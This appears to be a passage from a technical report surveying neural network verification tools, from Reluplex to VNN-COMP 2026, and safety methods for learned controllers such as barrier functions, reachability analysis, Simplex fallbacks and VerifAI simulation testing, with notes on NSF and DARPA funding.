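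In the small example, Reluplex would look for an input with *y* above 2.5. It might try *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 with the second unit's output set to 0.6, which makes *y* 2.6. But that unit's input is 0, so its output should be 0. Correcting the output lowers *y* to 2. Raising the unit's input to 0.6 instead means lowering *x*₂ to 0.4, which also makes *y* 2. Katz and colleagues' implementation allowed five repairs of the same ReLU before splitting on it. Here both halves of the split are contradictory, so no counterexample exists.

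The algorithm never has to split on many of the units. Katz and colleagues found that after it split on about 10% of them, the bounds on the rest were often tight enough to determine whether each was on or off.

Reluplex was tested on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had stored the right advice for every situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, reducing the storage needed to less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

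Earlier specialized tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. Reluplex proved, for each of 42 networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. It proved another property, about distant, slow intruders, for 41 of the 45 networks in a total of about four and a half days and timed out on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's output did not match the table, and Katz and colleagues planned to have that network retrained.

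On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit for each, Reluplex solved all eight, the best general-purpose solver solved three, and two well-known ones solved none.

### Calculating bounds instead

A year later, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) returned to interval arithmetic in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. Their tool, ReluVal, computes much tighter bounds through two main improvements.

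First, ReluVal carries formulas forward instead of numbers wherever it can. Suppose one unit computes 2*x*, another computes −*x*, and the next layer adds them, with *x* between 0 and 1. Plain intervals give a range of −1 to 2. Adding the formulas gives *x*, which has the correct range of 0 to 1. ReluVal switches to numbers when a ReLU could be either on or off, because no single linear formula then describes its output.

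Second, if the bounds are too loose, it cuts the range of an input in half and computes new bounds for each half. In the small example, cutting *x*₁ at 0.5 is enough to prove the property for the lower half, where plain intervals give *y* ≤ 2. Cutting the upper half at *x*₂ = 0.5 gives two more boxes, each with a bound of 2.5. Three easy calculations therefore prove the property without a solver. Different processors can also work on different boxes in parallel.

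On the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. The speedup ranged from almost none on one of the original ten properties to 4,729 times on another. Reluplex had timed out after a day on one property that ReluVal settled in under three hours. Some counterexamples that Reluplex had reported turned out to be rounding errors. ReluVal avoids this problem by always rounding its bounds outward.

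Wang and colleagues also ran the attack by Carlini and Wagner on 40 cases that they knew contained violations. Starting from 50 random points, the attack found violations in 24 cases and missed them in the other 16, so a failed attack did not prove that a case was safe. ReluVal found violations in all 40.

Splitting input ranges works well for a network with five inputs, but ReluVal was much weaker on images, which can have thousands. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units each, it proved 956 of 1,000 test images robust to changes of up to 1 in each pixel value, but only 721 for changes of up to 2. The share kept falling quickly for larger changes.

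For larger networks, researchers needed a better way to handle a ReLU that could be on or off. CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. If the unit's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive, then

ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*) / (*u* − *l*)

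The lower line is α*z*, for any α between 0 and 1. CROWN replaces the ReLUs with these lines and works backward from the output, one layer at a time, until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs alone. The extreme value of a linear formula on a box is easy to find, because it occurs when each input is at one end of its range.

In the example, the uncertain input *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2. Adding the first unit gives

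*y* ≤ 1.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.5 ≤ 2.5

That is just enough to prove the property without splitting. If the property were instead that *y* is at most 2.4, the bound would be too loose to prove it, even though it is true.

CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, and it adapts its lines to each unit. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, is a special case of CROWN with looser bounds. On its own, CROWN is incomplete. When its bound fails to prove a network safe, the network may be unsafe, or the lines may have been too far from the curve.

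### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two ideas. A verifier calculates a bound that takes little compute and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into an "on" half and an "off" half, and calculates a new bound for each. It can discard any half that it proves and split the others again. Once every ReLU is decided, the bounds can be exact, so the method is complete.

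Solvers for linear programs could include the extra condition from each split, such as *x*₁ < *x*₂, but they were slow and hard to run on graphics processors. CROWN was fast but could not include the condition. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) added it to CROWN using one additional number per split.

To see how this works, suppose that a later layer computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, and the verifier is in the half where *x*₁ < *x*₂. The ranges of the inputs alone give a bound of 2. But *x*₂ − *x*₁ is positive in this half, so adding any positive multiple of it can only raise the expression:

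2*x*₁ − *x*₂ ≤ 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + β(*x*₂ − *x*₁), for any β ≥ 0

Setting β = 1 leaves only *x*₁, which is at most 1, so the bound falls from 2 to 1. A poor choice of β loosens the bound but does not make it false. The verifier can therefore improve β with the gradient methods used to train networks, stop at any point, and still have a valid proof. It adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines in the same way.

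On a standard set of CIFAR-10 problems, Beta-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. α,β-CROWN, the tool built around it, won the 2021 neural network verification competition.

Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University described a more geometric approach in *NNV* (2020). NNV calculates the set of all outputs that a network can produce. It represents sets as *stars*, shapes with flat sides that stay stars when a layer stretches, rotates or shifts them. A ReLU cuts a star in two wherever its input changes sign. In the example, the pairs (*x*₁ + *x*₂, *x*₁ − *x*₂) form a diamond. The second ReLU keeps the upper half and flattens the lower half onto a line, and the largest *y* on either piece is 2. NNV can follow every piece exactly or save time by enclosing the pieces in one larger star. Using the larger star keeps the proof sound but may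 make it fail. The group also built NNV for networks inside a control loop, where it must also calculate how the physical system changes the sets.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organizers run all the tools themselves on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

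*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and a main track of 3,373 problems about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79%, NeuralSAT 78% and NNV 59%. The NNV group's *NNV3* (2026) extends the tool to video, networks that process graphs, and changes to a network's own weights.

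The winner's results on some of the benchmarks show where the difficulty now lies:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advice) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
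| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Three tools solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu benchmark within a limit of about two minutes per problem, and many took only a few seconds. Modern hardware accounts for some of the speedup since Reluplex, but better bounds also contribute a great deal.

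A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to prove things about it. The largest network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN solved all the problems about it. Some of those problems let only a single pixel change, so most of the network's units are known to be on or off from the start. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU. The two in the competition have only two or three layers. The transformer benchmark was also harder because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed it, had removed the problems that a simple method could already prove.

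ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. The result looks odd. It may be a real advance, but the score doesn't confirm that the proofs are correct, because the organizers penalize a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and no tool found any on this benchmark. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

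No verifier can be trusted completely, because verifiers are programs and can have bugs. NeuralSAT, for instance, had 94 wrong or unsupported answers. The organizers now include problems with known answers and hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Trust may become a more pressing problem as AI writes more of the software. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it came second with no recorded wrong answers.

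Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which runs a PGD attack and then tries CROWN's bounds without splitting. It solved 46% of the main track, which shows that nearly half of the problems are now easy. The gap between 46% and 94% roughly measures what branch and bound and years of engineering have added.

The 94% figure is not the share of real problems that verifiers can solve, because participants propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which ones belong in the main track, and each problem has to fit a time limit. Kaulen also contributed 60 problems about image classifiers that he had trained to make proofs easier, and the winner solved 63% of them.

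Those classifiers also show how much accuracy is lost in exchange for a guarantee. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 in each pixel value, one of them labeled 57.2% of ordinary images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove the label correct and robust for 35.5%. The network Carmon and colleagues trained in 2019 labeled far more ordinary and attacked images correctly, but without a proof.

On the traffic sign benchmark, all the solved problems were counterexamples. No tool proved even one sign robust.

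### Security money or formal methods money?

Formal methods researchers at Stanford developed Reluplex, and the only grant in its acknowledgements is from Intel. NSF funded only later improvements, with money from outside the core programs.

ReluVal came from a security group at Columbia. Wang and colleagues list support from NSF awards CNS-16-17670, CNS-15-63843 and CNS-15-64055, the Office of Naval Research and Google. The CNS prefix is consistent with SaTC funding but doesn't prove it. The SaTC award to Columbia and NYU for trustworthy deep learning is an unlikely source, because ReluVal appeared in April 2018 and that project began later that year.

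The same award is a more plausible source of funding for Beta-CROWN. Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana worked on both tools and were still at Columbia in March 2021, during the three-year project, but this doesn't establish a connection.

NNV is an obvious candidate for FMitF funding because the program makes small grants for research tools, but the evidence is thin. In the 2026 competition report, Ladner, Johnson and their colleagues acknowledge NSF awards 2107035, 2220401, 2220418, 2220426 and 2238133, along with support from the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. They don't name the NSF programs, and the awards may have supported any of the nine organizers. Two companies, Safe Intelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing.

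Loris D'Antoni held the FMitF award at Wisconsin for explaining models' decisions. During the award, he and two colleagues published a method for proving that certain language classifiers withstand changes to their input text. This work is closer to verification than anything in the award's abstract, but again only the person and the dates connect it to the award.

On this evidence, the case that security grants funded proofs about neural networks is slightly stronger than the case for formal methods grants. The clearest example from a core program is the MIT project on robust machine learning, a SaTC award whose abstract includes networks designed for verification. The awards that supported ReluVal may strengthen the case. No comparable FMitF award for proving properties of networks has turned up. FMitF made its first awards after Reluplex and ReluVal had appeared, so it could not have founded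 the field. It could still have paid for much of the later engineering, where grants are hardest to trace.

Neither program seems to have been decisive. Without their grants, the field would still have had Reluplex and the ACAS Xu benchmark that came with it, which other researchers used to measure their progress.

### Finding something worth proving

ACAS Xu was a fortunate first case because its engineers could specify what good advice looks like, although they got some of it wrong. One of their properties was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, which had a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, even for distant aircraft. The engineers then decided that this behavior was acceptable and that the specification needed correcting.

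Nobody has a formula for what a stop sign looks like, so researchers instead prove that small changes to a photograph whose label they already know won't change the network's classification. These proofs don't guarantee that the network will classify the camera's next photograph correctly.

Networks that process language are even harder to verify. The safeNLP benchmark includes a classifier that should recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. To build the benchmark, researchers generated paraphrases of each question, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the results. A verifier then checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the far larger model that produced the numbers. A paraphrase that nobody generated may also fall outside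 the box.

One response is to learn the specification too. In another benchmark, a generative network produces slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier analyzes the generator and the classifier together. A simple range of generator settings then represents every plausible slant. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 72 of these problems. The guarantee depends on the generator's quality, however, because the proof doesn't cover any kind of slant that the generator never learned to produce.

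A different reply comes from Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. They argue that the field has put its effort into faster algorithms and neglected the languages in which people state what they want to prove. Guy Katz and Taylor Johnson, who helped build Reluplex and NNV, are among the eleven writers, so this is partly self-criticism. They find four faults in VNN-LIB, the format that most tools use:

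- It can refer to only one network at a time, so nobody can ask whether a compressed network behaves like the original.
- It is long-winded. The robustness of a small image classifier takes one line of mathematics and a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.
- It has no formally defined meaning, so users can't be sure that a file expresses what they intended.
- It has no link to datasets, although most specifications are about the images in one.

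Two newer languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, address these faults. In CAISAR, a user writes one short specification, which the software translates for many verifiers. Vehicle works with fewer tools, but it can catch errors such as mismatched image sizes before verification starts. It can also pass a result to a proof about the larger program that contains the network.

In 2026 researchers released version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB format, which has a formal grammar and can describe several networks at once. Every benchmark in that year's main track came in the new format, and four others existed only in that format. The organizers want to drop the old version next year.

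Cordeiro and colleagues are right that better specification languages would help with properties that an engineer can state but can't easily give to a verifier, such as a comparison between two networks or a requirement that an output rise with an input. Better languages help much less when nobody can state the property. Cordeiro and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A specification should apply only to inputs that the network will really meet, but in most cases there is no precise definition of that set, so researchers use small regions around the training examples instead. For a chatbot, nobody has a formula for honest answers, and nobody can define *X*, the set of conversations it will have.

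A team can still prove properties of the small components around a large model, such as a filter that screens its inputs, if someone can specify what the filter must catch. The prospects are better for networks that control machines, because engineers already know how to write "stay in the lane" as a formula about positions and speeds.

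## Safety guarantees for learned controllers

An engineer can write "stay in the lane" as a formula, but proving that a car will obey it requires analyzing the car as well as the network that steers it. Researchers have four main approaches. They can compute bounds that contain every path the system could take, filter the controller's commands, search for failures in simulation, or monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler controller when necessary. The proofs so far mostly cover systems described by a few variables, and they hold only if the mathematical model of the machine is correct.

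The link to NSF is clearer for learned controllers than for attacks on models or proofs about neural networks, because several of the main papers name CPS awards.

### Why a proof about the network is not enough

A controller works in a loop, so each command changes what its sensors read next. If a steering network turns slightly too far left, its next input shows the road from a slightly wrong position, which its training data may have rarely covered.

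Suppose a verifier has proved that the network's mistakes never move a car more than 1 cm further from the center of its lane in any one step. If the rest of the control loop shrinks any offset by 10% per step, a car that starts in the center never strays more than 10 cm, because at that distance the correction cancels the largest possible new mistake. If the loop instead enlarges the offset by 10% per step, the proof about the network still holds, but the car could be more than 11 meters from the center after 50 steps.

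The ACAS Xu proofs cover the advisory a network gives at one moment, but not whether two aircraft will miss each other after a series of advisories.

Tools for verifying neural networks don't extend easily to a control loop that includes the machine. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) point out in *Verisig* that the standard tools rely on ReLU networks being made of linear pieces, while most machines move according to nonlinear differential equations. A team could approximate the machine with a second ReLU network and verify the two networks together, but it would then have to show that a proof about the approximation also holds for the machine.

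### Enclosing every possible path

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states, where a state is the list of numbers (such as position and speed) that describes the system at one moment. Software calculates a set guaranteed to contain every state the system could be in a moment later, then repeats the calculation from that set. If none of the sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period analyzed. An overlap may be a false alarm, because each set also includes some states the system can't reach, and this excess can build up over repeated calculations.

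Verisig makes this possible for a network in a loop by turning the network into differential equations too. It works on networks whose units use the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), or its close relative tanh. The method has four steps:

1. For a unit with input *z*, define *g*(*t*) = σ(*tz*), where *t* is an artificial time. At *t* = 0 the value is always 0.5, and at *t* = 1 it is the unit's true output. For *z* = 2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.88.
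2. Use the fact that *g* obeys a simple differential equation, d*g*/d*t* = *z* × *g* × (1 − *g*).
3. Run all the units of the first layer from time 0 to time 1, feed the results into the second layer, reset the clock and continue to the output.
4. Attach the equations of the machine, and give the whole system to an existing reachability tool called Flow*.

Ivanov and colleagues first tried this on Mountain Car, a standard exercise with two state variables, position and velocity, in which an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Researchers normally consider the exercise solved if a controller averages at least 90 over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues wanted to prove a score of at least 90 from every starting point, so they divided the starting range into 13 intervals and analyzed each separately. They succeeded for 12 intervals, which took 8 to 24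 minutes each. In the remaining interval, they found a starting point from which the car scored only 88, a failure that an average over random trials could easily hide.

Their second system was a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Six state variables described its position and velocity relative to a planned path, and a small network chose among eight actions at each step. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the drone would stay within 0.32 meters of its path for 30 steps, close enough to avoid the obstacles around it. The proof took about seven and a half hours of computing in total. It covers only starting positions in a square 10 cm wide, and the model includes no wind or other disturbance.

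### A safety filter worked by hand

A reachability proof applies to one trained network, so developers who retrain the network have to redo the proof. A safety filter avoids this by correcting the network's commands without changing the network itself.

A safety filter might limit a vehicle's approach speed to 0.5*d* meters per second, where *d* is its distance in meters from an obstacle. Suppose a learned controller constantly commands 8 meters per second. At 20 meters from the obstacle, the limit is 10, so the filter leaves the command unchanged. At 10 meters, the limit is 5, so the filter reduces the command to 5.

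In this idealized model the vehicle never reaches the obstacle. Write *d*′ for the rate at which the distance changes, so that the rule becomes *d*′ ≥ −0.5*d*. Now consider the product *d* × e^(0.5*t*). Its rate of change is e^(0.5*t*) × (*d*′ + 0.5*d*), which the rule keeps from being negative. The product starts at 10 and therefore never falls below 10, so

*d*(*t*) ≥ 10 × e^(−0.5*t*)

The right side is 3.7 meters after two seconds and about 7 cm after ten, but it never reaches zero. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so the distance stays positive as long as the filter works, even if the controller is untrained, badly trained or taken over by an attacker.

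The filter's guarantee, however, depends on an accurate measurement of *d*. If the sensor reads 1 meter too far, the filter allows a speed of 0.5(*d* + 1). That is still half a meter per second when the true distance is zero, and the vehicle hits the obstacle after about 4.8 seconds. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 1 meter can subtract 1 meter from every reading and restore the proof, but the vehicle then stops 2 meters short when the sensor reads 1 meter too near.

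A proportional error does less harm. If a sensor always reads 20% too far, the limit becomes 0.6*d*, and the distance still never reaches zero. The worst case is a camera system that misses the obstacle altogether, because the filter then has no distance to use.

The model also assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. To follow the limit exactly, the vehicle would have to brake at 0.25*d* meters per second squared. That is a comfortable 2.5 at 10 meters but 10 at 40 meters, which is more than most cars can manage.

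### Barrier functions

The rule in the example is a simple case of a control barrier function. An engineer chooses a function *h* of the state that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then allows only commands for which

*h*′ ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. In the example, *h* is the distance *d*, and α(*h*) is 0.5*h*. The system can lose safety margin quickly when it has plenty, but must lose it more slowly as the margin shrinks.

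According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), earlier methods often required that *h* never decrease, which would have stopped the vehicle from approaching the obstacle even from a kilometer away. The newer condition also drives the system back into the safe set if noise or a modeling error pushes it slightly outside.

The filter picks the allowed command closest to the learned controller's request. For many machines this is a quadratic program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. Controllers of this general form have run on a walking robot and on scale-model cars, updating 200 to 1,000 times a second.

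*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a chosen speed but slows down behind slower traffic. The model's state variables are the car's speed, the speed of the car in front, and the gap between them. The disturbance is the front car's acceleration or braking, which the paper assumes stays within fixed limits. The safety rule is that the gap in meters must be at least 1.8 times the car's speed in meters per second.

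In one simulation, a car started at 18 meters per second, 150 meters behind a car traveling at 10, and its driver wanted to go 22. The controller always kept the required gap. The car reached the driver's chosen speed when there was room and otherwise settled to the speed of the car in front. However, it accelerated and braked harder than typical comfort limits allow, because the first version of the controller did not limit the force at the wheels. Ames and his coauthors therefore derived a second barrier function that accounts for the braking limit, so that the car starts to slow down early enough.

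None of this involved a trained model, since the speed controller was designed by hand. But the safety rule doesn't depend on where the request comes from, so the same mathematics can protect a learned controller.

Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) proved in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* that if a small, bounded disturbance pushes a system off its model, the system stays in or returns to a set slightly larger than the safe one. The larger the disturbance, the larger that set. If wind pushed the vehicle in the example toward the obstacle at an extra 0.2 meters per second, the guarantee would weaken from "*d* is at least 0" to "*d* is at least −0.4," and the designer would have to put the edge of the safe set 40 cm in front of the obstacle to compensate.

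### Calculating the safe set

Someone has to find a suitable *h*, which is easy for a distance and hard for a machine with complicated dynamics. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates one. The method treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbance. For each starting state *x*, a computer finds

*V*(*x*) = the smallest safety margin the system will ever have, if the controller always makes the best choice and the disturbance is always as harmful as possible

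While *V*(*x*) is positive, the system can be kept safe, and the learned controller can issue any command. When *V* falls to zero, the filter must apply the best safe action.

For example, suppose full thrust slows a falling drone by 5 meters per second squared in still air, and a disturbance could reduce that by 1.5. The guaranteed deceleration is then only 3.5 meters per second squared. A drone falling at 2 meters per second needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 meters to stop. The learned controller can keep experimenting above that height, but at 0.57 meters the filter has to apply full thrust.

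Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) tried this on real quadrotors in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. Earlier teams had protected aircraft during learning with a safety net or a human pilot ready to take over. Fisac and colleagues used a model with two state variables, height and vertical speed, and assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 meters per second squared in either direction. The quadrotor had to avoid the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 meters.

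The drone started in midair with all the learning algorithm's weights set to zero, so the algorithm's first action was to let it fall. The safety controller applied full thrust and stopped the drone just above the floor. It had to keep intervening for a while, which slowed the learning because the algorithm learned little from commands that were not its own. The drone climbed toward its target after about 40 seconds and was roughly following the planned heights after 60 seconds, and it never crashed during the experiment.

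A motion capture system in the room supplied the drone's position, so the experiment largely avoided the sensor problem. It also involved only two state variables. The method stores *V* on a grid, and at 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though some larger systems can be split into parts and analyzed separately.

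### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers don't always need the full safe set. In a design often called a Simplex architecture, a learned controller runs the machine most of the time, and a monitor checks whether a simple, well-understood backup controller could still bring the machine to safety. The monitor switches to the backup just before that stops being possible.

The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the learned controller makes an obvious mistake, or the vehicle will not have room to stop. A car traveling at 8 meters per second whose backup brakes at 4 meters per second squared needs 8 meters to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 0.8 meters between checks, so the monitor must switch no later than 8.8 meters from an obstacle.

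With this design, engineers need to prove guarantees only for the backup and the switching rule, so they can retrain the learned controller without repeating the proof. A barrier filter has the same advantage and interferes less, since it can change a command slightly instead of replacing it.

A safe fallback is necessary but not always available. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't, and a medical device may harm the patient by switching off. CPS-VO, the CPS research community's website, lists a grant to Homa Alemzadeh at the University of Virginia for run-time safety in medical systems that people and machines operate together. A person who isn't ready to take over is a poor backup. Fisac and colleagues note that handovers to human pilots are notorious for causing accidents. VeHICaL set out to address the same problem in cars.

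### Searching for failures in simulation

The methods above need equations for the machine and a reliable estimate of its state. A system that steers by camera often has neither, because nobody has an equation for what a runway looks like at every hour and in all weather. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) takes a more modest approach and presents a toolkit that looks for failures in a simulator. The user specifies what the whole machine should do, such as keep a minimum distance from traffic cones, rather than what the network should see.

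A search proceeds as follows:

1. The user describes the possible scenes in Scenic, a programming language for random scenes. A short program can say that a car is stopped somewhere in a lane with another car 5 to 8 meters behind it.
2. VerifAI picks one scene, and the simulator runs the whole system in it.
3. A monitor scores the run by how close the machine came to breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it.
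4. VerifAI uses the score to choose the next scene, moving toward conditions in which the machine did badly. It can also pick scenes at random or spread them evenly.
5. VerifAI records the failures in a table, so the user can look for what they have in common.

In one test using VerifAI, a simulated self-driving car had to go around a broken-down car behind some traffic cones. The neural network failed to detect the cones if the broken-down car was orange, so the self-driving car changed lanes too late and crashed. An orange car behind orange cones could easily occur on a real road, unlike a change of up to ε in every pixel.

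In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used VerifAI to analyze TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing built to steer a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the plane's position from a camera on the wing, and a hand-written controller steers the plane toward the centerline. The plane had to get within 1.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. The researchers varied the plane's position and direction, the clouds, the rain, and the time of day.

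In more than 4,000 random runs, the plane met the requirement only 55.2% of the time. The table of failures showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and veered off where another runway crossed the plane's own. It was also surprisingly unreliable on clear afternoons, when the light was good. Fremont and colleagues suspected the plane's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. When they gave the controller the plane's true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed every test it had failed before, which showed that the network had caused all of those failures.

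They retrained the network on new images from the simulator, keeping the size of the training set the same:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Trained on varied random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Trained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Trained with more scenes from the problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

However, the last version did worse than the two before it on the rest of the runway. When Fremont and colleagues instead gave the network trained on random scenes further training with extra pictures of the runway intersection, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Even after finding a failure, developers may not know how to fix it without causing others.

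A search that finds no failures is still weaker than a proof. If 4,000 random runs had all succeeded, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.075% on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. That bound would hold only for this simulator and for the distribution of scenes defined by the Scenic program.

### Cameras and large models

For systems like TaxiNet, the best available evidence was a measured failure rate, which was 14% after retraining. Fremont and colleagues called this "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never meant to deploy the prototype. Reachability tools can't simply use the camera image as their state, because each frame contains hundreds of thousands of numbers or more, and predicting the next frame requires a model of everything in view.

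One newer approach is to learn that model as well. By 2025 researchers were training "world models," networks that compress camera images into a short list of numbers and predict how the list will change after each action. They then ran a version of the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation on that list. This extends safety filters to hazards that are hard to write as a formula, such as a robot arm spilling a bag's contents, because people can label examples of the failure instead. But the calculation is approximate, and the result is only as reliable as the world model. If the training data included no examples of a certain kind of spill, the model may predict that nothing will happen.

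Some robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models can have billions of parameters, whereas the networks that Ivanov and colleagues verified in a closed loop had a few dozen units. A filter or backup controller works with a network of any size because it only checks the command that comes out, so these methods have remained more applicable than closed-loop proofs as models have grown. They can prevent a robot arm from hitting a person if something else reliably measures where the person is, but they can't detect when the model has misinterpreted an instruction and is putting the wrong medicine in a patient's tray.

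NSF still funds this work through its Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS) program. GRASP Lab's *GRASP faculty receives new NSF award* reports a medium-sized CPS award to three University of Pennsylvania professors for robust learning in systems that rely on perception. According to CPS-VO's *Solicitation/ Call For Funding Proposals*, all applicants under the 2025 call must give quantitative measures of success and explain how they will validate their results.

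### What if the model is wrong?

Each of these theorems is about a model, so it doesn't establish that the real machine is safe. Verisig's quadrotor model, for example, leaves out wind. Fisac and colleagues call this mismatch between model and reality a fundamental limitation of all model-based safety analysis, and they point out that cautious assumptions don't remove it. If engineers assume large disturbances, the safe set shrinks until the learned controller can hardly do anything, but if they assume small ones, the real disturbance may exceed the assumed limit, and the guarantee no longer applies.

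They reply that a machine can check its assumptions while it runs. Their drone compares its actual motion with the model's prediction and estimates the disturbance at each height and speed. From these estimates, it calculates the probability that the disturbance is still within the assumed limits. If that probability falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the drone is well inside its supposed safe set.

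They tested this by placing a fan near the floor and turning it on about 45 seconds into a flight. The model allowed for disturbances of up to 2 meters per second squared but included nothing like the fan. The drone repeatedly hit the floor without the check, but with it, the drone detected the mismatch as it descended and stayed out of the affected area.

In another flight, the drone used 10 seconds of data to replace its cautious disturbance limits with learned limits that turned out to be too optimistic. The check detected that the measured disturbances were close to the new limits and kept the drone away from the floor until it had enough data for a better estimate.

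This check works well for errors that show up gradually in something the machine measures. The fan's effect grew stronger closer to the floor, so the drone had a warning before it was in danger. A sudden gust at low height might have left no time to react. The check also assumes, mainly, that disturbances change smoothly from one state to the next, and the fast version used in flight guarantees safety only locally. It can't help with an obstacle that the sensors never detect, because the measurements will then match a model in which the road is empty.

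Monitoring therefore reduces dependence on the model but doesn't eliminate it. A University of Pennsylvania team has a similar plan for systems with learned components. Some evidence about the environment isn't available until a system is in use, so the team is working on ways to evaluate that evidence at run time and add it to the overall safety argument. Ruchkin's current CPS award supports work on an earlier step, discovering which assumptions a guarantee depends on.

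### CPS grants and DARPA contracts

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge funding from two CPS projects, ActionWebs (award 0931843) and FORCES (1239166), and from the Navy and Air Force. Judging by the first award number, NSF probably received that proposal around 2009, the year of the program's first competition. CPS was therefore funding safe learning on real drones years before the 2021 call listed machine learning as a core research area.

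The two barrier function papers from 2016 share three CPS awards: 1239055, 1239037 and 1239085. Ames (2015) describes the first as a CPS Frontier project about machines that can fail within milliseconds, such as cars that lose traction and robots that walk through rubble. The abstract doesn't mention machine learning, so a keyword search would miss this relevant grant too.

VerifAI and the TaxiNet study both list the VeHICaL award, so they count toward CPS too. They also list three other NSF awards without naming a program. Both acknowledge support from two programs of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA): BRASS and Assured Autonomy, which is for guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn. Boeing developed the TaxiNet system for Assured Autonomy. NSF therefore helped pay for VerifAI, the general tool, and DARPA paid for much of the industrial system on which the researchers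 tried it.

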